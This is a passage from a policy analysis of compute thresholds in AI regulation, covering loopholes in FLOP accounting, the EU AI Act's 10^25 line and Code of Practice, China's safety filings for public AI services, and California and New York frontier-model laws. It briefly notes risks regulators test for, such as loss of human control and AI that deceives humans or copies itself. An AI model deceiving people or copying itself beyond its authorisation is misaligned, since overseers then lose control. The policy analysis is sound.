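One option is to keep the threshold but count more compute toward it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a correction for each loophole. For distillation and similar reuse, a regulator would multiply the model's training compute by up to ten to account for the compute saved. DeepSeek-V3 would then count as up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold but under the American one. Even with a tenfold correction, a startup would have to spend at least $2–3 million on its own training to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the change would not affect most startups.

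A rule that counted the teacher model's entire training would be far harsher. Suppose a startup spends about $250,000 to train a model with 10^23 FLOP on 10 billion tokens of answers bought from a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters. Producing those answers takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so counting them adds 2 percent to the startup's total. If the teacher's training took 10^26 FLOP and the rule counts that as well, the startup's total grows a thousandfold. Its model then crosses the American threshold, and an evaluation and the yearly compliance cost add another $200,000. The startup may also be unable to calculate its total, because the teacher's developer doesn't have to tell customers how much compute it used.

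Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, mostly avoid this problem. They would count everything a developer does or buys for a project, including training its own teacher model, but exempt open models and data it gets free from others. DeepSeek would have to count R1's training toward V3, although the $5.6 million it reported for V3 leaves that training out, while a startup that downloads R1 would not have to count it. To stop developers from abusing the exemption, they suggest counting anything the same developer released openly in the previous six months or so.

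The exemption protects startups but leaves some risk uncovered. A company could download Kimi K3, train it further in hacking with reinforcement learning, and count only the compute it added toward the threshold. Casper and colleagues note that a second, lower threshold could cover further work on models that are already large, as SB 1047 tried to do, but they make no recommendation.

Counting a whole project's compute also means counting failed runs and abandoned versions. Final training runs made up only 10 to 23 percent of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so if a company had one project, its total could be four to ten times the compute of the final run. A 10^25 threshold would then apply to final runs as small as 1 to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which cost a few million dollars. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemized report, which would be a modest burden for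 OpenAI but a real one for a company whose engineers have never had to record their failed experiments. They would let developers use estimates and leave out work done only to reduce risks, so that safety testing doesn't push a model over the threshold.

For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra compute once it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used in the original training. For a base model of 10^26 FLOP, that is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $30–45 million, so hardly any startup would reach it. But they base the 15 percent figure on evidence that fine-tuning with that much compute improves performance by about 2 percent, and their examples are models from 2022 or earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that further training can now improve performance by much more.

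The computation used to run a model is the hardest to count fairly. If using more of it can cut the training computation needed by a factor of 100, a regulator could treat a model of 10^24 FLOP as equivalent to one of 10^26, and so regulate companies whose training runs cost $2–3 million. The developer of an open model also doesn't know how much computation its users will use. *Beyond Training* therefore proposes separate controls on models in use.

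### Moving or replacing the line

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that lawmakers plan to change the number and, if necessary, what it measures.

Pretraining loss is one possible replacement for compute. It would reflect better data and methods automatically, and Pachocki proposes it as a basis for limits that leading companies could share. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Regulators using it as a filter would treat Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro as about equally dangerous if, as Maier infers, the two share a base model. They would also need a common set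 of secret text on which to test every model, since OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

Lowering the compute threshold is simpler, and at first it would do startups little harm. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3. A developer at that level spends $6–10 million on the training run at current prices, so $200,000 for an evaluation and a year's compliance adds 2 to 4 percent to that cost.

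Repeated cuts to the threshold are a problem because the cost of testing doesn't fall with the cost of training. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, matching V3 took only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, or $1–1.6 million. The same $200,000 is then 13 to 19 percent of the training cost, and that share keeps growing. A revenue condition could exempt the startup, but its model would go untested. For models this cheap, a $2,000 screen does more good than another cut in the threshold, because the startup pays for a full evaluation only if its model scores high enough to cause concern.

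## The EU AI Act's 10^25 line

The EU AI Act contains the most developed two-stage design in force. It sets a compute threshold, specifies which computation counts toward it, and gives developers a way to contest the result. These provisions have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

### Two lines and a notification

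The Act's lighter duties apply to "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. By the same reasoning, a model that only outputs DNA sequences would probably fall outside these rules at any size.

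Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who give a model away under a fully open licence can skip the first two. None of these duties involves testing for dangerous capabilities. A startup that spends $1.5 million on a training run gets about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 line, so it would have to do the paperwork but would not have to pay for tests.

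The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The underlying legal test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total to within 30 percent before the main training run starts.

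The guidelines also settle several disputes about which compute counts. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a teacher model used for distillation don't count. DeepSeek would therefore not have to add R1's training to V3's total, as it would under the proposal by Casper and colleagues. Developers can still use distillation to stay under the line, but a startup doesn't have to find out how much compute went into another developer's teacher model.

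### Arguing a model out, or bringing one in

A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can try to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. According to the European Commission, the developer should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and preferably details of the model's design and data. The developer bears the burden of proof. It can't argue that a capable model is harmless because of its safeguards, since the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

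The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and the guidelines' description of the procedure gives no deadline for a decision. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially. This is a useful way out of the duties for a company with a large but mediocre model, since it mostly requires ordinary benchmarks, which cost far less than a full evaluation.

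The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the European market. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

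The Commission's power to designate models below the line suits a model like DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled the leading models of its day. It is less suited to cheap models that catch up later, because the Commission must find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it expects that standard to rise over time. In 2028, a small model with the hacking skills of today's leading models might be dangerous but too far behind to qualify on its capabilities. The Commission might also fail to notice such a model, since nobody has to test models below the line for dangerous capabilities.

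### What a developer owes above the line

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out steps for meeting the Act's duties for systemic-risk models. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies and can expect more questions.

A developer that follows the Code has four weeks after notifying the Commission to adopt a framework for assessing and managing the risks. Before releasing the model, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Its testers must get at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most of these evaluations.

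Outside evaluators must also test the model. A developer is excused if it looks for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. There are few evaluators, so some developers will probably need this exception.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may release the model only if they are. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but doesn't have to wait for approval. A small company therefore avoids a queue that could hurt it more than the test itself. The drawback is that the company with the most to gain from a release also judges whether it is safe, at least until the AI Office intervenes.

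The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, according to the text reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. A developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer's security must take account of attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

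A developer must also repeat the assessment before it releases a change that materially affects the model's abilities. This could cover a jump like the one from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, if K3 is above 10^25, as it seems to be. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the developer can't avoid this requirement by calling each version a minor update.

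### Relief for small firms and familiar models

The Code lets small companies and "small mid-caps", which in EU policy generally have fewer than 750 employees, write less detailed reports, have one board member instead of a committee oversee risk, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These allowances mostly reduce administration. Testing a model above the line is no easier for a small company, which must still protect the model from theft.

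Developers save more when a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, called a "safe reference model" in the Code. The earlier model must have reached the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have passed the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm. The developer then doesn't have to use outside evaluators, update its report every six months or publish a summary.

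This is a sensible use of a simple screen, but it helps established developers much more than new ones. The developer must know the reference model well. The European Commission assumes this for a company's own models, and for other models only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. OpenAI can compare a small new model with its own previous flagship. A company releasing its first large model has no previous flagship of its own, and it can't use OpenAI's because it doesn't have access to that model's parameters.

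An open-weight model might serve as a reference if its developer has published enough about it. But if that model qualifies only because it came out before July 2025, the newcomer's model can't be more capable than the models of that time. The AI Office could assess a few recent open-weight models and publish what other developers need to use them as references.

The Code also exempts a model from the security duties if people can already download a more capable one. That makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, and the exemption could save a challenger a good deal of money.

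### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on none of these duties. The European Commission says the company becomes responsible as a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

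The costs below assume $20–30 million for each 10^25 FLOP.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | Cost of that much training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | $70,000–100,000 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | $4–6 million |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | $33–50 million |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $7–10 million |

Most fine-tuning startups use far less compute than this. The 49-hour job on one chip described earlier takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a third of the compute used to train any model above 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. A startup that crosses the line with an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its changes and the data it used, but one that modifies a systemic-risk model this much takes on the full set of duties.

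A developer can also become responsible for a systemic-risk model by training an existing model further. For example, a startup might take an open model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and train it with another 4 × 10^24, at a cost of $8–12 million. Because this is more than a third of the original compute, the startup becomes a provider. Under the guidelines, its total also includes the compute used to train the weights it started from, which brings it to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The startup would therefore seem to owe the full duties, although it paid for only 39 percent of the training.

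The one-third limit also leaves a company a lot of room to make a model more dangerous. If Kimi K3 took 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could use a fifth of that compute, costing roughly $6–17 million, to train it to hack without becoming a provider. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how changes above a third affect the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to expect of a developer whose weights anyone can download. Pistillo and Villalobos's suggested limit of 15 percent would cover this example, but the Commission expects few modifications to reach its own limit for now, and it may change the rule as the technology develops.

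### What compliance costs

The most detailed published estimate of compliance costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, released it as negotiators were settling the final Act. The estimate covers the European Parliament's earlier draft, which the group considered the most demanding version under negotiation.

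| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

At 10^24 FLOP, the compliance cost includes €362,500 for five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. The internal evaluation takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute. Some of these assumptions are cautious. The estimate allows for a second outside evaluation in case the model fails the first, and it counts the cost of a quality management system for every model, though a company could presumably use one system for several.

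The percentages look small partly because the investment is large, as it includes buying the chips instead of renting them and €41 million of staff costs whatever the size of the model. If we treat a euro as a dollar, the compliance cost is 3 to 5 percent of the cost of renting chips for the final run at current prices for a model at 10^25, and 27 to 41 percent at 10^24. All research compute is four to ten times the final run in Denain and Wu's figures, and the compliance cost would be about 0.4 to 0.9 percent of that total at 10^25 and 3 to 8 percent at 10^24.

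The Future Society's conclusion that the cost is negligible is fairly well supported at the EU's 10^25 threshold, but less so at 10^24, where the group wanted tougher duties. The estimate also leaves out the cost of securing the model and assumes that every affected company already has a team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses. That assumption was reasonable for the six companies the group counted above 10^24 in 2023, but a company that reaches the threshold for the first time may have to build such a team.

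There is little other evidence. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code gives no cost. It cites a German government estimate for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but those systems come under a different part of the Act. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged even the draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. His judgment doesn't settle whether smaller companies could meet them.

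### The companies near the line

The smaller companies that the 10^25 line affects are challengers with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. The main European example is the French company Mistral, which EY (2025) lists with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as likely to face the systemic-risk duties. The rules also apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer their models there. Of these, Moonshot is probably above the line with Kimi K3, and MiniMax and Z.ai could each afford a training run of about 10^25 FLOP.

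The Future Society's figure of roughly $1 million would be 0.7 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The group's higher figure for a 10^26 model would be about 0.06 percent of the spending of a leader that spends $2.5 billion. MiniMax's burden would be about twelve times as large relative to its spending, but 0.7 percent is unlikely to decide whether the company survives. The relief for familiar models may matter more to competition, since the leader can use it for many of its smaller releases.

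### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and order changes. In serious cases, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A challenger with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30 percent of it, ten times the share that a large company risks. The Commission can set lower fines and has promised to act proportionately. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

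The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on general-purpose models to report violations. It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

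The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, but not enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The delay comes from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that grew out of the Digital Omnibus the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's August announcement mentions no change to the 10^25 line.

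### A fixed line in a growing industry

The 10^25 FLOP threshold was close to the compute used in the largest training runs when lawmakers set it. The largest 2024 run recorded in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than four times the threshold. The paper's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. If so, a model at the threshold would use less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest model.

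In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that the total computation used for AI grows about fourfold a year. They allocate 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models and divide that share among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. This gives a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. About half of the 165 would be below 10^26.

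They also consider a relative line, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The median number of new models it would cover stays at 14 to 16 a year, although the 90 percent ranges go as low as 6 and as high as 35. The middle column below is each year's median total subtracted from the next year's.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
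|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 |

The forecast is rough, and its direction is much more credible than its exact numbers. It relies on a database of notable models, which misses some smaller ones, and it includes models that may never reach the European market. Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted it to data from those same years, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

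A fixed line will cover smaller companies over time because the price of crossing it falls. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a 10^25 training run that costs $25 million now will cost about $13 million at the end of 2028 and about $5 million at the end of 2031. A compliance cost of $1 million would rise from 4 percent of that price to 8 percent and then about 20 percent. Companies that cross the line later will also tend to have less money than those that crossed it first.

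A relative line would spare them and keep the regulator's workload steady. But companies would find it harder to plan, since their duties would depend on rivals' training runs, which may be secret. One enormous run could also raise the line enough to exempt every competitor's next model. More fundamentally, a model doesn't become harmless when another company trains a bigger one.

The EU uses a fixed compute threshold to decide which developers must notify the Commission, but it decides which to exempt by comparing their models with the most advanced ones. A company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will have to notify the Commission, but it should easily be able to show that its model is far behind the most advanced. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, that model will be about as capable as one trained with 10^26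 FLOP today. Exempting it would be reasonable if defenders had caught up by then, for example by fixing the software flaws that such a model could find. If they hadn't, the Commission would be exempting a model about as dangerous as those it now requires developers to test.

The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law. Raising the threshold would help small developers, and a benchmark tied to a fixed level of danger could still cover dangerous models that fall below it. But the Act gives the Commission this power so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", which fits a threshold that moves with the most advanced models better than one tied to a fixed level of danger.

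## China's safety checks on public AI services

China comes closest to testing AI models without a compute filter. Since mid-2023, companies there have had to put generative AI services through a safety check before offering them to the public, however little compute was used to train the model. A public chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute was below both the EU and American thresholds, needs the same check as one built on a far larger model. More than a thousand services have passed. The check mostly covers what a model says, with very little testing of what it could help someone do.

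### Which services need approval

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Research is exempt, as are company and industry tools that don't directly serve the public.

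Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Some industry insiders said that regulators also included products meant only for businesses.

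So China does filter models, by whether the public can use them. A tiny model behind a public app needs the check, while an enormous one that a company uses only for research does not. This makes sense for offensive content, which does little harm unless people see it. It makes less sense for a model that can break into computer networks, because a thief could steal it from a company that never offered it to the public. The Measures also regulate services, and a company that only publishes a model's weights is arguably not providing one. This could be a large gap, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

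Two scholars quoted in Bit Wise disagreed about how strict the system is. One said companies merely registered their assessments, while the other thought the process worked more like a licence, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support the second view, since regulators can test a service before launch and keep it offline.

### What the test covers

The current national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

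- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, which matter mainly for services such as medical or financial information

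A company needs three banks of test questions, and testers draw a random sample from each.

| What the questions test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

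The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The first bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 of its 2,000 questions, and the company can choose the topics of the rest.

The standard covers training data too. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

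The company first tests the model itself or hires an outside assessor, an option allowed under an earlier document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It then gives the provincial regulator user accounts for testing the model. If the regulator isn't satisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

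A company that writes its own test questions can make them easy. The regulator's tests partly protect against this, especially because their content is secret, but the secrecy also leaves startups unsure what they have to pass. The lawyers and other insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed only that the content of the answers would be the main concern.

### How little it covers dangerous capabilities

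The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive humans or copy itself. The instruction came with no test questions or pass mark, and the 2025 standard omits it. None of the 31 risks is about biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as content that endangers health or that the law prohibits, but a company doesn't have to include any questions about them.

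Adding such questions would not make the test a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable when the bad answers are insults, but a single useful answer could be enough for someone trying to make a weapon. The test also rewards refusals, which are only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

China's system provides some evidence of how a broad testing requirement affects companies, but not of how many dangerous small models a compute threshold misses.

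### The cost of the test and of the wait

Most of the test's cost is labor. A text-only model has to answer at least 2,600 sampled questions, which would cost about $130 in computing at the price used earlier for question sets. People have to read 1,600 of the answers and 4,000 items of training data, which takes 120 hours, or three weeks, at two minutes per answer and one minute per item. Writing 3,000 questions at five minutes each takes another six weeks. At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier, the labor comes to about $46,000, well above the $2,000 screen but less than half the cost of a full evaluation.

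The times are guesses, and Chinese salaries may be lower. A company can also reuse its questions for its next model. But it has to update them every month and its list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week, and it needs staff to monitor the service and handle complaints. For a very small company, these continuing duties could cost more than the test.

gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that one-on-one guidance from the Beijing authorities has cut the average filing time from four months to two. During a two-month wait, the example fine-tuning startup would spend about $333,000, more than three times the price of a full evaluation, though not all of it would be wasted, since the staff can work on other things.

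The city of Beijing also subsidizes the process through four service stations that offer free safety testing and help with filings, according to Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026), a report on a city press conference. An official said the stations had greatly reduced time and cost, but the report gives no amounts. The service is similar to the publicly funded testing that some people propose elsewhere, and it probably helps small companies most, because large ones already have compliance staff.

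### Approval that carries over

A company doesn't need a full national filing if its app or feature directly calls a model that has already passed. It registers with the local regulator instead, and must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The 2024 document also required companies building on someone else's foundation model to choose one that had completed a filing.

For many startups, this matters more than the price of the test. If the example fine-tuning startup could rely on the original developer's evaluation for all four of its products, its burden would fall from 25 percent of its budget to 5 percent, leaving only the fixed cost. It might also launch sooner.

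It is less clear how much a company can change a model before losing this advantage. *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz assistant that went through a full filing even though it uses a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The lighter route is for apps that call a model "directly", so adapting the model further may trigger the full process, and a startup that misjudges this could lose months.

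Carrying approvals over would also work fairly well for dangerous-capability evaluations when a startup accesses a model only through an interface. The original developer still controls the model and can cut off a customer who misuses it. The startup might add tools that make the model more capable, but a good evaluation should already have included such tools. Carrying approvals over works less well when the startup further trains an open-weight model, as the jump in hacking ability from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests.

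Carried-over approvals hurt competition in one way, by steering startups toward developers that have already completed a filing. Those developers gain customers partly because of the rule. With so many filings, startups should have a choice of suppliers, although a filed service isn't necessarily a model that others can build on.

### How many services have passed

The table's 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

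| Period | New full filings | New lighter registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2024 | 302 | 105 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 520 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than filing. In the first two months of 2026, regulators completed 48 filings and 46 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In September and October they completed 133 filings and 224 registrations.

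Although the tests are fairly shallow, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up with the volume. The lawyer said it was considering sorting models by risk, so that only the riskier ones would need the thorough process. The regulator has since become much faster and now completes about 50 full filings a month.

These totals don't include every AI product on the market. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of services that have completed either process. Some of the 14,000 may have been registered and broken other rules, but the figure suggests that many companies skip the process. A startup that follows the rules may therefore be competing with others that pay nothing for compliance.

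### Who gave up and who gained

Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the testing requirements slowed companies down at first, with some waiting several months for an answer. Others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. So the rules drove some companies out of this market, which is consistent with the startup argument, but Sheehan doesn't estimate how many left or say whether they were small.

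The regulator publishes only successful filings, so official figures can't fill this gap. Companies also don't formally fail, because they can change their models and try again until they pass or give up. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of 305 Chinese models had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily been turned down, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

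Sheehan also points out that China largely caught up with the United States while it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. He doesn't credit the rules for this, and thinks capital, talent and computing power matter far more than regulation. His evidence refutes the claim that mandatory testing must cripple a country's AI industry. But the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba is weak evidence of whether the rules kept five-person companies from launching.

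MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 startups were founded in those six months. The totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) imply only 240 new filings and 163 new registrations over the same period, together less than one for every hundred new companies. Most of the 55,000 must be selling to businesses, still building a product, or operating without approval. The rules therefore haven't put founders off starting AI companies, but small companies may still find the approval process hard.

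Large companies may have gained some advantage from helping to write the standard, because a company that helps draft a test knows early what it will require. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, alongside universities, government bodies and smaller developers such as ModelBest. To find out whether this advantage or the burden of filing shifted customers to large firms, researchers would need to compare market shares, rather than counts of filings, from before and after the rules, as Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg did for Europe's privacy law.

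### The same volume with deeper tests

China's experience shows that a broad testing requirement can coexist with many new entrants when the test is fairly cheap and approvals carry over. It is much weaker evidence about a rule requiring deep capability tests. At this year's pace, China will complete about 600 full filings in twelve months, while Britain's AISI, which tests far more deeply, has studied about 15 systems a year.

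Fully evaluating each of those 600 services would cost $60 million a year and occupy about 215 specialists, at the earlier estimate of $100,000 and 18 weeks of specialist time per service. China could easily afford this but might not have enough specialists. Without the lighter route, about 620 more services a year would need evaluations, which would roughly double both figures.

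## US laws and bills that add a company-size test

American lawmakers have mostly tried to spare startups by applying the heaviest duties only if a model took a great deal of compute and its developer is a large company. Because a developer must meet both conditions, adding the size test can only reduce the number of companies covered. This is good if the exempted companies' models are harmless, but the test can also exempt a small company whose model is dangerous.

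### The state laws

California's SB 53, the first of these laws, has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a big company can't escape the upper tier by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

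A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $200–300 million, so even the companies in the lower tier would not be startups in the ordinary sense. They would have raised a lot of money but have little revenue.

Such a company has fairly light duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It may not lie about catastrophic risks or punish employees who report them. It does not have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, or publish the results if it does. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers.

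Large developers, the upper tier, must do much more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes their core duty as publishing a plan for how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Even for these companies, SB 53 requires disclosure more than testing. It doesn't list required tests, set a pass mark or make developers get state approval before releasing a model. But a large developer must follow the plan it has published, so a promise to run certain tests becomes a legal duty. A company that promises thorough testing therefore has a greater risk of being fined than one that promises little, because it has more promises it could break.

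The law's definition of catastrophic risk also narrows what developers must look for. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to qualify. A cyberattack counts under the clause on autonomous conduct only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step might therefore fall outside that clause, even if the model helps a great deal.

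Amendments to SB 53 raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which called the result "a very light-touch approach". The higher threshold exempted companies with revenue between those figures from the heavier duties, but removing the audits probably mattered more because it left the largest companies to assess themselves.

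New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's pattern, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has adopted a similar framework in SB 315. A company that complies in California can presumably reuse much of its work in the other two states, so complying with all three laws should cost much less than three times as much as complying with one. A company with a small legal team may still struggle to keep track of three deadlines and three regulators.

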